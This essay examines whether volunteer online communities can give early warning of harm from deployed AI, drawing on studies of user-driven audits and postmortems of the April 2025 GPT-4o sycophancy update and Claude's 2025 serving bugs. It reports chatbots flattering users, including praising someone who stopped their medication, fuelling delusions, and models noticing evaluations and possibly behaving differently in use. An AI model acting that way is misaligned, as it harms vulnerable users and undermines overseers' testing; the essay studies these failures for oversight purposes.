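# Volunteer online communities as an early warning of harm from AI systems

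## How volunteer communities work and how AI is overseen after release

In 2025, the volunteer moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts, announced that they had banned over 100 people who seemed to have delusions fuelled by chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. The press often calls such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. A more careful term is AI-related delusion, meaning a false, firmly held belief that forms or grows in long exchanges with a chatbot.

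A volunteer online community is a group of people who use a website to discuss something they share, under rules that unpaid members write and enforce. Several times, members of such communities have described a fault or harm in a deployed AI system (one that the public already uses) before its developer, the company that trains and runs it, had explained or measured the problem. Oversight of AI means the arrangements by which someone can notice that a deployed system is doing harm and get it corrected. Whether these communities should count as part of that oversight depends partly on how people run them and partly on who else monitors AI systems after release.

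### How a moderated community works

About 121 million people used Reddit each day in 2025. The site is divided into many communities, called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/" and which set their own rules. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities, about thirteen each. Because the rules differ, one subreddit might allow a post claiming that a chatbot has become conscious and chosen its user as a messenger, while another might ban the user for it.

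Volunteer moderators write and enforce these rules. The chat service Discord and the streaming site Twitch rely on them too. Facebook and TikTok mostly use automated flagging and paid contractors, who apply one standard to everybody, according to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025).

A post to a Reddit community may first run into a filter. Moderators can set up AutoModerator, a tool that flags or holds back posts whose text matches patterns they choose, and Reddit runs its own spam detection across the whole site. Members can report posts that get through. Filtered and reported posts go to the moderation queue, where moderators can approve them, remove them, mark them as spam or lock their comments. Moderators can also ban the author, write to the author, or log a note for their fellow moderators. They can explain their decisions but don't always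 do so. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, quotes the company on the "unclear removals" that new users encounter.

A post that a filter holds back appears only in the moderation queue, so moderators see material that ordinary members and researchers reading the public forum do not. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 moderators, a few of whom scan the queue for clusters of similar reports and could notice a trend during this routine work. But the queue lists only suspected rule-breaking. If a chatbot has talked someone out of taking their medication, and that person writes a calm, on-topic post about how well it is going, the post may break no rule, so nobody reports it and it never reaches the queue.

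The filters are changing. In August 2026 Reddit opened a tool named Rules Hub to newly created communities, after trying it with moderators from more than 700 communities. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to judge whether a post violates the intent of a rule. Moderators choose whether the tool sends a suspect post to the queue, holds it back or removes it automatically, and they can read logs of its actions, as Horne (2026) describes in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. The following month Reddit said that new communities, and those that had never used AutoModerator, would no longer be able to use it to remove, filter or approve posts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*. In a new community, a language model may therefore make the first decision about a post that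 describes harm from a language model. If the moderators have chosen automatic removal, they will learn of a run of strange posts only by reading the logs.

Reddit's paid employees, or admins, enforce a Content Policy that applies to every community. They can suspend accounts and ban whole communities, and they hold moderators to a code of conduct. Volunteers still do most of the work. In a report required by California law, Reddit counted about 2.1 million items flagged as possibly hateful in the third quarter of 2023. Volunteer moderators removed 377,612 of them by hand, and Reddit's own staff removed 28,846.

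According to the same report, the platform's staff look for the categories named in the law (hate, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference) and for violations of Reddit's own rules, such as those against spam and impersonation. All of these concern what a post might do to other people, so none fits a post whose author has been harmed by another company's chatbot. There is therefore little reason to expect Reddit to count such posts, even though it holds all of them.

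### Three kinds of observer

"Community reports" is a loose phrase, and it covers people who see quite different things.

Moderators see posts from many people in one place over months or years, which gives them a rough baseline. If a type of post that used to appear monthly starts appearing daily, a moderator is well placed to notice, even without looking for it. But moderators see only the parts of a chatbot conversation that someone pastes into a post, and they know nothing about people who don't post.

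Ordinary users notice when a product changes. Someone who gives the same chatbot similar work every day has a personal baseline, and a thread that begins "is it just me?" lets hundreds of people compare theirs. These users can see the system's output and repeat the same request. Some set up systematic comparisons. A user-driven audit is an investigation of an AI system's behaviour that its users begin and carry out themselves. But users can't see whether the developer changed anything. This matters more than it would with ordinary software because an AI system can give different answers to the same input, so a few bad answers in a row may be chance.

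Support groups consist of people who were harmed, often together with their families. They know individual cases in more depth than either of the other observers, sometimes including the full chat transcripts and what was happening at home or at work during that time. People join only after the harm has occurred, so the groups learn about it late. Their cases are also heavily selected, because people who had similar conversations and weren't harmed have no reason to join. The cases can therefore show how a harm unfolds, but they are almost no help in estimating how common it is.

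### Who else watches an AI system after release

Developers test their systems under controlled conditions before release, but the systems also need monitoring afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons why testing before release is not enough. Real use varies far more than any test. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

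The developer has by far the best view of how its system behaves after release. It can draw on its own tests, usage data, automated flags and the feedback buttons inside the product. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of automated monitoring. Fast classifiers screen the system's inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more thorough ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for failures that only show up across many conversations. In principle, such monitoring can identify people in trouble as well as people misusing the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its uses identifying vulnerable users whom a system may be harming psychologically.

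Automated monitoring still has gaps. Staff have to check the alerts, and a more sensitive detector produces more of them. Keeping detailed logs of private conversations raises privacy concerns. Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of production incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure shouldn't be applied to delusions or flattery, because a fault in a cloud service is a different sort of event, and one that engineers have long practice in detecting automatically. Automated monitors would probably do worse with harms that build up slowly in somebody's life. A developer may be able to read in the logs that a user feels chosen, but won't see there that the user has also stopped sleeping or left a job unless the user typed it. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detecting some harms with diffuse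 effects depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

Outside researchers can question a chatbot through the same product as anyone else, run surveys and study public posts. They can also repeat a test and publish the method, which forum users rarely do. But they don't have the conversation logs, and their access to the forums is shrinking. In September 2026 Reddit announced that on 31 October it would stop accepting new requests for its public data interface, which outside software uses to read the site, and that it would close public access in March 2027. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that academic researchers are among those who will have to move to Reddit's own developer platform or hold an agreement with the company. Reddit cites large-scale scraping as the reason. Hutchinson adds that the company is hiding more content from visitors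 who haven't logged in. Moderators have also complained about Reddit's plan to end its RSS feeds, which let software pick up new posts without a login, on 13 November. One told the company that the feeds were the only way to find out about posts in some communities, Constantin writes.

Incident databases collect cases from many companies. An incident report is a structured account of an AI harm that someone sends to a developer, a database or an authority. The AI Incident Database accepts such reports from the public and includes near misses, while the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, scans reputable news media. The people who maintain these collections can spot the same failure in two companies' products, which neither company could do alone, but they can't record cases that nobody has published or submitted. Sidhu and colleagues raise another problem,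 still unsolved, of whether to count one incident or many when one model harms many people in the same way.

Journalists can interview the person affected, read the transcripts with that person's permission and question the company. But they work case by case and depend on somebody coming forward, and a dramatic case makes a better story than a typical one. Other layers of oversight also draw on their reporting. If a moderator posts an announcement, a reporter writes it up and a database adds the article, a reader may count three independent confirmations of the harm when all three come from one post.

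Unlike the others, regulators can demand information and in some cases order a company to change or withdraw a product. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act, among other instruments, relies on companies to monitor their high-risk systems after release and to report serious incidents. A regulator that relies on these reports mostly knows what companies tell it, and the legal definitions of a serious incident tend to start at grave outcomes such as death or serious damage to health. A chatbot that has become a little too agreeable with millions of people would be hard to fit into those definitions.

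No one in this arrangement sees every sign of harm, and those who see some of the signs share information poorly. Rao and colleagues identified the lack of sharing about incidents as one of the general problems, based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers.

### Some terms

Five words come up constantly in arguments about what forum reports are worth.

- *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Example: a user describes a plan to sink a pension into a hopeless business, and the chatbot calls it visionary. Rao and colleagues list sycophantic behaviour among the problems that people have reported in systems after release.
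- A *regression* is a worsening of a system's behaviour after a change to the model or the software around it. Example: a chatbot that summarised contracts well on Monday leaves out clauses after an update on Tuesday.
- A *signal* is a pattern of reports that gives reason to investigate but does not yet prove a cause. Example: within two days, forty people write that the same chatbot has started praising everything they say.
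- A *false alarm* is a pattern of reports that investigation does not bear out. Example: the forty people rerun their old requests, and the answers are no more flattering than before.
- The *denominator* is the number of people or conversations from which a count of reports comes, and without it nobody can turn the count into a rate. Example: 100 bans mean one thing in a forum where 1,000 people post and another where 100,000 do.

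### What makes a warning early

A report from a community can be true and still be useless as an early warning. Three tests separate the useful ones.

To count as early, a community's warning has to come before other sources. This is hard to establish because anyone can read the date on a forum post, but outsiders usually can't learn when a developer's staff first saw the problem in their own data unless the company publishes an account. A post that appears a week before the developer's public statement may still have come after an internal alarm. Without the internal record, one can say only that the community was the first to report the problem publicly.

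A warning also has to be specific enough to investigate. An engineer can do nothing with "The bot feels off today", but can work from a report that gives the product and version, roughly when the behaviour began, and a conversation that others can try to reproduce. This test conflicts with the previous one because the earliest reports are often the vaguest, and the developer or a journalist may find the problem first while users gather dates and examples.

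Finally, a warning has to reach someone who can act on it, and who that is depends on the remedy. A moderator can remove a post, ban its author or point the author towards help, but can't alter the chatbot. Only the developer can do that, though a regulator might order the change or newspaper coverage might embarrass the developer into making it. Any of these people could read a post on a public forum, but unless it is somebody's job to do so, whether the post reaches them is largely luck.

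## Three views of the role communities should have

Warnings from public forums could reach people who can act on them in several ways, each reflecting a different view of the role volunteers should have. A law or an industry agreement could require developers to answer the reports communities send them. It could instead require developers to find the problems themselves. Or it could require nothing of the forums, with developers and regulators expected to read them.

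- On the *recognition view*, communities should be an acknowledged part of oversight, with official channels for their reports and a right to an answer.
- On the *official-duty view*, oversight is the duty of developers and public authorities, who hold the data, the power to fix a system and the legal liability. Relying on volunteers excuses them.
- On the *leads-only view*, developers, researchers and authorities should treat public posts as leads to investigate, while volunteers have no duties at all.

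### The case for recognition

1. Users run into harmful behaviour that a developer's own tests miss.
2. By comparing what they see, users can turn one odd experience into evidence that other people can check.
3. Without an official channel, a company's response depends heavily on how much publicity users can raise.
4. A channel with a right to an answer would make the response depend more on the evidence.
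5. People who find harm that others miss, and who could get it corrected if somebody had to answer them, are doing part of the work of oversight.

Conclusion: communities should be a recognised part of oversight, with reporting channels and a right to an answer.

A right to an answer would require the developer to say, within a fixed time, whether it had looked into a report, what it had found and what it would do, even if it disagreed with the report.

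There is good evidence that users find things developers miss. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) describe a product team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine companies, all of whom had tried involving users in algorithm audits. Ten had also tested products within their own teams, and they described blind spots that more internal testing would not remove. For example, one worked on a language product whose developers didn't speak the language.

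Shen and colleagues call user-driven audits "everyday algorithm auditing" because the audits arise from people's normal use of a system. They searched news and social media and found 15 cases, four of which they studied closely. These audits tend to start when someone notices a problem by chance. That person tells others, the group proposes and tests explanations, and in some cases the company changes something. The search could only find cases that had attracted some attention, so it can't be used to estimate how often such efforts end unnoticed.

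The best-known case began on 18 September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, was tweeting about a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. He posted a picture of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's automatic cropping showed only Madland, who is white, in the preview. He flipped the picture and got the same result.

Strangers then tested the cropping software fairly well. One user made long images with the US senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. The user swapped their ties in case McConnell's red one was the reason, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer joined in to explain that the software did not use face recognition. Twitter had said that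 it tested the software for bias before using it.

The company took longer to respond. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023), it apologised on 1 October and explained that the software predicted which part of a picture people would look at. In May 2021 it stopped using the software to crop pictures, and later that year it ran a public competition to find more biases in the code.

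Swapping the ties was a proper control because it changed only the ties. But users chose which pictures to try and which results to share, so the threads could not show how often the software favoured lighter faces. In the terms of the previous section, the threads produced a strong signal, but measuring the difference between groups required a separate statistical analysis by other researchers.

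In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how ordinary people find such problems. They recruited 23 users from varied backgrounds, who spent about an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud and then kept a 14-day diary of possibly harmful behaviour in any system they used. Some later discussed the diary cases in four group workshops. The diaries produced 160 reports with supporting evidence, covering race, gender, age, disability and religion, among other things.

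The researchers paid participants $5 a report, up to $30 each, and told them what to look for, so the 160 reports don't show how much people would report unprompted. They do suggest that people without special training can collect usable examples. What participants noticed depended a good deal on who they were. Looking at the same search results for "beautiful woman", one participant thought every race was represented and another saw nobody with a different skin tone. This is a reason to have many observers, but it also means that two honest reports may contradict each other.

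In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built IndieLabel, a tool to help users move from collecting a few examples towards auditing a whole system. They tried it on a classifier that rates how toxic comments are. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, identifies this classifier as Perspective API, a widely used moderation product. The user rates a few comments, and the tool compares these ratings with those of the many people whose judgements trained the classifier, much as a film site compares one viewer's taste with other viewers'. It uses the comparison to predict how the user would rate the remaining comments. It then shows the topics on which the user's predicted ratings differ most from the classifier's, and helps the user write a report.

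Seventeen participants without technical training used IndieLabel. They found problems that formal audits had already identified. They also found that the classifier let through veiled hate and flagged slurs that the groups concerned have reclaimed, problems that had received less attention. The method relies on a stock of comments that many people have already rated. No such stock exists for months of private conversation with a chatbot, so the result applies only partly to chatbots. AVID, a project that catalogues failures of AI systems, argues in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that users still discover harm far too rarely, partly because they lack the skills and the time.

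#### Publicity and the right to an answer

People can find a fault without getting the company to respond. In January 2019, some twenty months before Madland's tweet, a researcher noticed that the same cropping software had cut off the heads of both women, but neither man, in a picture of two women and two men tweeted by the news site VentureBeat. Hardly anyone joined in, and nothing came of it. Shen and colleagues note that the people who started the two audits had Twitter followings of comparable size, and they leave open why only one audit took off.

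Two rating sites show a similar mismatch between evidence and attention. Users of Booking.com found that a hotel would still score 2.5 out of 10 if they gave it the lowest mark on every item. Anyone could check this, but it got little publicity, although the company did eventually lower the minimum to 1. Small businesses that suspected Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to advertise got a great deal of publicity without ever proving their case. (Shen and colleagues count almost 700 lawsuits against Yelp, but an article they cite for the number is about complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission.)

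Li and colleagues gathered 17,984 tweets from four user-driven audits and coded 1,800 of them by hand. In these tweets, users guessed at causes, supplied evidence, added context, spread the word or expressed outrage. The last two seemed especially important for getting companies and authorities to respond. All four cases were prominent, so this is a reasonable interpretation and not a measured effect. It agrees with what the practitioners said from inside their companies. Eight of the 12 expected companies to put some users' complaints ahead of others', which one described as a matter of "yelling power".

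These accounts support the claim that publicity matters too much, but they also cast doubt on the proposed remedy. The practitioner who spoke of yelling power imagined two reports about the same product, one from a large group of researchers at a major institute and one from a single user at a community college. This practitioner said the business team would have to put the researchers first. A channel alone would therefore only give the company more reports to choose from. An obligation to answer each report is meant to prevent the company from choosing among them.

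Of these studies, *Understanding Practices* comes closest to proposing such an obligation. It suggests borrowing from security "bug bounties", in which an outsider reports a flaw privately, the company has a fixed time to fix it, and the outsider may publish the flaw if the company doesn't. The paper doesn't test the idea, which would also suit some harms better than others. A user can publish a biased image crop without much harm to anyone except the company, but publishing a chat that fed somebody's delusion might expose that person to strangers.

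#### Are communities "early-warning sensors"?

All of this shows that users find faults, but not that they find them first. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) make that stronger claim in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, writing that online communities often function as "early-warning sensors" that document harm well before developers or regulators formally acknowledge it.

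They cite three works for this. One argues for a research agenda on AI incidents, another classifies the harmful behaviours of AI companions, and the third discusses using social forums to teach drivers the shortcomings of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. None of them is about when users report problems relative to when developers learn of them. The phrase also sets a low bar, since a developer may know about a problem for months before formally acknowledging it.

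Zhu and colleagues collected 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 on r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, two subreddits about harm from AI, but their own study did not measure timing. Language models helped assign each post a main theme, and a separate classifier scored its emotions. The largest group of themes, at 38.57%, concerned difficulties with self-regulation, such as compulsive use, relapse and recovery. The theme counts add up to only 1,185 posts, so the percentages describe about half of the collection.

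The breakdown still helps show what a developer would get from reading such forums. Posts mainly about mental-health harms and harmful outputs made up 4.73% of the total, and posts about platform failures and incidents another 2.28%. Much of the rest was advice, mutual support, argument and worry about the future, including fears of extinction. A developer could investigate some of the reports. For example, one person described more than a year with a single AI companion that turned distant after an update, and the developer could check that against its record of changes. But such reports appear to be a small part of what people write, even in forums devoted to harm from AI.

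#### From biased pictures to chatbots

Most of the user-driven audits above concern pictures, search results or ratings, where anybody can see the output and repeat the test. Shen and colleagues distinguish problems that a single output can show from those that require comparing several outputs, which helps in judging how far the findings apply to chatbots. When Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, nobody needed to show that it did so often. But when Latanya Sweeney, a professor, found an advertisement about arrest records beside her own name, she had to search for many other names to establish that the pattern was racial.

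Users usually have to compare replies to detect sycophancy, because one gushing reply proves little. They would have to show that a chatbot praises bad plans as readily as good ones, or that it praises bad plans more than it did last month. AI-related delusion is even harder to recognize, because the person affected may take the chatbot's agreement as confirmation and see nothing to complain about. DeVos and colleagues warn that a system can harm people without their knowledge. Someone else then has to report the harm, perhaps a relative or a moderator who has read many similar posts. The evidence that users can recognize harm is therefore strongest for faults they can see and reproduce, but the cases that have worried moderators most are often not of that kind.

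### The case for official duty

1. The duty to look for harm should fall on those who can detect it, measure it and stop it.
2. Developers have the conversation data and the power to change the system, and authorities can compel them to use both.
3. Volunteers have neither, and they see only part of the harm.
4. If volunteers count as part of oversight, developers and authorities can do less themselves and spread the blame for what everyone missed.

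Conclusion: developers and authorities should carry out oversight themselves, and nobody should count on volunteers for it.

This argument combines points that several works make for other purposes, so it should not be attributed to any of them. It still allows people to complain. Drivers report faults to car manufacturers without anybody calling them safety inspectors, and a chatbot's users could do the same.

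Companies can see much more about their systems than users can. Thousands of Twitter users tested the cropping software but still depended on the company to tell them that it worked by predicting where people would look. DeVos and colleagues saw the same dependence in their workshops. One group, trying to decide whether a report showed gender bias in YouTube's recommendations, wanted to know the viewer's age, gender, search history and advertising settings, much of which YouTube could presumably have looked up. Ten of the study's 23 participants said they had difficulty knowing whether there was any bias at all.

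Users can't see some harms at all. DeVos and colleagues give the example of software that helps public employees make decisions about child welfare or predict who will reoffend. The employees use the software, but its mistakes harm families and defendants, who often can't see what it produced. A forum of satisfied users could miss these harms for years. Several practitioners also worried that an audit run entirely by users might further marginalize some groups. If regulators relied on the forums to find harms, they would pay the most attention to harms affecting the kinds of people who post.

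Only the claim that volunteers give companies an excuse turns these limits into an objection to recognition, and the evidence for it is thin. One practitioner feared that a company would be "ethics-washing" if it collected reports from its most marginalised users and didn't act on them. *Understanding Practices* also raises the possibility that companies could co-opt users' labour for purposes the users wouldn't have chosen. Neither concern shows that a company cut its own monitoring because users were doing some of it.

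However, some practitioners used outside reports to press their companies to do more. Five of the 12 had sought out users' reports partly to persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing, and three did this kind of work on their own initiative, outside their official roles. Whether recognising communities would weaken or strengthen developers' own efforts probably depends on the terms, such as whether a company could cite community reports as evidence that it had met its legal duties.

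The official-duty view also has a problem, because the party with the best data may not want to find harm. Half of the practitioners mentioned the risk of bad publicity. One said that a report from users would be extremely useful if it went only to the company. When developers asked another what percentage of users thought the recommendations were bad, the practitioner could offer only a "complex story", which a product manager called "distracting and counterproductive". A duty to look for harm does not by itself overcome this reluctance, and liability may even increase it.

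A defender of the official-duty view would answer that authorities exist to handle this, since they can demand the logs. But regulators still rely mostly on companies' own reports, so the view would work only with an authority much better informed than the present ones. Until there is one, supporters of the view have to accept a gap in oversight or let public reports fill it.

### The case for using posts only as leads

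1. Public posts sometimes describe harm that nobody else has recorded.
2. A post rarely establishes what caused the harm, so someone with more data has to investigate.
3. Developers, researchers and authorities can read public posts without giving the people who wrote them any work.
4. Duties would burden volunteers and might change what they report.

Conclusion: those with the means to investigate should use public posts as leads, and volunteers should owe them nothing.

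This argument also combines several works and is not their authors' stated position. Shen and colleagues come close to part of it when they suggest that experts could use everyday users' observations in systematic investigations. They think Twitter's competition worked roughly this way, because the entrants started from ideas that users had already formed. But they also want designers to build tools and discussion spaces for users who audit, which is more than the leads-only view requires.

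The cropping case is a fair model of how this might work. Nobody had asked Madland to look for bias in Twitter, and he noticed it while writing about a different company. A duty to monitor might not have made him notice it any sooner. Formal tasks could also make people worse observers. Six of the 12 practitioners worried that too much guidance, or the wrong kind, would teach users to think like the development team, when users are consulted because they think differently. Shen and colleagues suspect that rewards could weaken people's existing motives, and that experts who join a discussion could dominate it. *Understanding Practices* adds that searching for harmful outputs might do lasting psychological damage, as moderating violent material can. None of the studies tested these predictions.

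Someone would have to sort the leads, and an investigator who followed up only the most popular complaints would lose much of the benefit of reading the forum. DeVos and colleagues point out that what looks like noise may be a real disagreement between social groups. A practitioner described the same problem with an imaginary panel on which everybody except auditor number 39 finds an output harmless. In ordinary data labelling the team would throw out number 39's answer, but in an audit that may be the answer the team most needs.

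The weakness of the leads-only view is that a lead is useless if nobody follows it up. The tweet about the two women was public in January 2019, on Twitter's own site, and Twitter kept the software for more than two years. Supporters of the view could respond by requiring developers to assign staff to read forums, log what they find and record what they did about it. That would be sensible, but it would bring the view close to the official-duty position, since reading forums would become one of the developer's duties. Supporters of the two views would still differ in how much weight they give to the posts. A supporter of official duty could drop the forums once internal monitoring was good enough, while a supporter of leads would expect internal monitoring always to miss something.

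Outsiders also see only the posts that filters and moderators leave up. The bans on r/accelerate became known because the moderators chose to announce them. If they had used quiet exclusion, removing people without announcing it publicly, without telling them why, or both, a researcher reading the forum might have concluded that it had no problem. Only the moderators could have corrected that impression, and under this view nobody may require them to.

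Reading posts without asking also raises a question of fairness. People on a recovery forum write to get help from one another. Zhu and colleagues did not redistribute the original posts and summarised the ones they used as examples, but they quoted short phrases from users word for word. Someone who posts at a low moment may not want a chatbot company's staff to read the post, even if the staff have good reasons and nobody could be identified.

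### Four questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the facts may differ between kinds of harm. A community could notice a regression quickly but be slow to recognise a delusion, in which case no single view would be right for both.

If users regularly describe faults before developers know of them, the official-duty view is much less appealing. The choice between the other two views then depends on how useful the earliest posts are. If engineers can work from the posts as written, developers need only read them. If the posts become useful only after users have gathered dates, versions and examples, those users are doing skilled work that developers need, which is a reason to give them a way to report faults and get a reply. If developers usually knew already but were slow to act or to tell anyone, the official-duty view is more appealing, because the remedy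 would be to make them act and disclose.

False alarms weaken the recognition view most, because it gives communities a right to an answer, so every false alarm takes work to address. Under the leads-only view, an investigator can drop a weak report with little effort. A community that misses most harms can still be worth reading for the ones it catches, but a lack of reports doesn't show that a system is safe. The more harms communities miss, the stronger the case for leaving the main job with developers and authorities. The case for recognition is strongest if communities can check most reports themselves before sending them on, perhaps with tools like IndieLabel.

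Suppose moderators often remove people who seem unwell, without explaining why or telling anyone outside the community. This would weaken the leads-only view, since the public posts would leave out the cases that matter. It could support the recognition view if an official channel let moderators pass on anonymous counts and direct people to help. But it might equally show that volunteers are the wrong people to handle such cases and that giving them official standing would endorse poor treatment. The responsibility would then belong with developers and health services.

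*How much work would an official role add for volunteers?* Recognition is easiest to defend if reporting takes little extra time, or if somebody pays for it and supports the people who do it. If it would add a lot of unpaid, distressing work, the other two views look better because neither gives volunteers new duties. Under either of those views, though, volunteers would still have their existing work, such as deciding how to respond when someone experiencing a delusion posts in their forum.

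## Did users notice faulty model updates before developers did?

Updates have dates, which makes them the easiest place to check whether users notice a fault before the developer does. Checking also requires the developer's internal record, and in three cases the developer published part of it in a postmortem, a technical account of what went wrong. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published one in May 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published one in September 2025 and another in April 2026. Because the companies are describing their own mistakes, their explanations of motives deserve more suspicion than their admissions that a test failed.

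### GPT-4o, April 2025

Users were complaining about ChatGPT's flattery before the update that made it famous. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on 27 March. By 22 April, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) had cited Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about a chatbot that was relentlessly cheerful and wouldn't push back on bad ideas. OpenAI's staff knew of the general problem by February, when members of its model behaviour team told a reporter that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise".

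The next update made things worse. Before releasing it, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), had experts talk to the model, and ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline results generally looked good and the A/B users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

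- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- Friday 25 April onwards: users complained "right away" about unearned praise, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished New York Times report.
- Sunday 27 April: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.
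- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.
- Friday 2 May: OpenAI published its postmortem.

Many of the complaints came with evidence that others could check, and VentureBeat (2025) collected several. As a test, one X user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and had left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user. Josh Whiton asked about his own IQ in badly misspelled English, and the chatbot put it at 130 to 145. Neither example proves that anything had changed, since the March version might have answered similarly. However, a Reddit user named DepthHour1669 wrote that ChatGPT used to be good at answering a friend's questions about relationship troubles, but now agreed with every negative thought and recommended breaking up.

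DepthHour1669 was less reliable about the cause, accusing OpenAI in the post's title of "psychologically manipulating" its users. OpenAI's later explanation was less sinister. The Decoder reports that the new version won its A/B test because users came back more often, and that managers approved it to put engagement first. Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for three days in 2023, came closest to the later explanation when he blamed the practice of shaping a chatbot's personality with A/B tests.

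Users didn't discover the model's sycophancy before anyone at OpenAI did, but accounts differ on how much the staff knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, whereas The Decoder reports that the model behaviour team found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Khaleej Times, citing three employees, adds that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. On either account, some testers were uneasy before the release but couldn't stop it, and OpenAI reversed it in four days because of public complaints.

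### Ratings and written complaints

OpenAI had plenty of feedback from users before the release, and some of it helped cause the fault. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often reward agreement, so the new signal probably favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

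The A/B test then had much the same bias, because its measures included thumbs-up counts. A model trained to collect approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A rating records whether one person liked one answer when they read it. If ChatGPT calls a user's hopeless plan brilliant, the user may sincerely press thumbs-up. A written complaint can describe how the system used to behave, what happened afterwards, and what a better answer would have been. Someone other than the user can also write it. The friend with relationship troubles had no obvious reason to press thumbs-down because the system was agreeing with them, so it took an onlooker to notice the problem.

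Only the keenest users write complaints, a weakness that ratings share to a lesser degree. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and quite possibly most of them liked the update, as users in the A/B tests had. The complaints couldn't show whether most users liked it, but they could still reveal a fault, because a chatbot that congratulates people for stopping their medication is faulty even if it is popular.

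The complaints did less to help users who had written in before 25 April, because OpenAI went back to the March version, which, as The Decoder notes, also had sycophancy problems.

### Claude, August to September 2025

In Anthropic's first case, the faults were in the serving system, the software and hardware that run a finished model for the public. The model itself had not changed. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and engineers have to make the answers equally good on each. The dates below come mostly from learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of the company's postmortem.

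- 5 August: some requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, began going to servers set up for much longer conversations. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests.
- 25 and 26 August: two more bugs appeared. A misconfiguration sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. Separately, a rewrite of the code that picks each next word exposed a fault that could discard the most probable word. An older workaround had been hiding this fault since December 2024.
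- 29 August: a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent far more of them to the wrong place, and negative reports jumped. On the same day Anthropic announced that another model, Opus 4.1, had been degraded from 25 to 28 August and that it had already undone the change responsible. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) preserves the notice.
- 31 August: the routing error peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
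- 2 to 4 September: engineers deployed the first fixes.
- 9 September: Anthropic confirmed two bugs beyond the one it had announced in August.
- 17 September: it published the postmortem. The last fixes went out around the same time.

It is less clear when the complaints began. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) places them in August and early September, and says the trouble at first looked like normal variation. Most users had little chance of noticing the routing error while it affected fewer than 1% of requests. By the end, it had affected about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at least once. Some people were affected repeatedly, because a conversation that went to the wrong server tended to stay there. Their complaints were accurate, and so were the reports of colleagues who had noticed nothing.

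Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still do well on a test. Privacy controls were another obstacle because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Even a perfect description of the fault on Reddit might therefore have left engineers without the conversation they needed.

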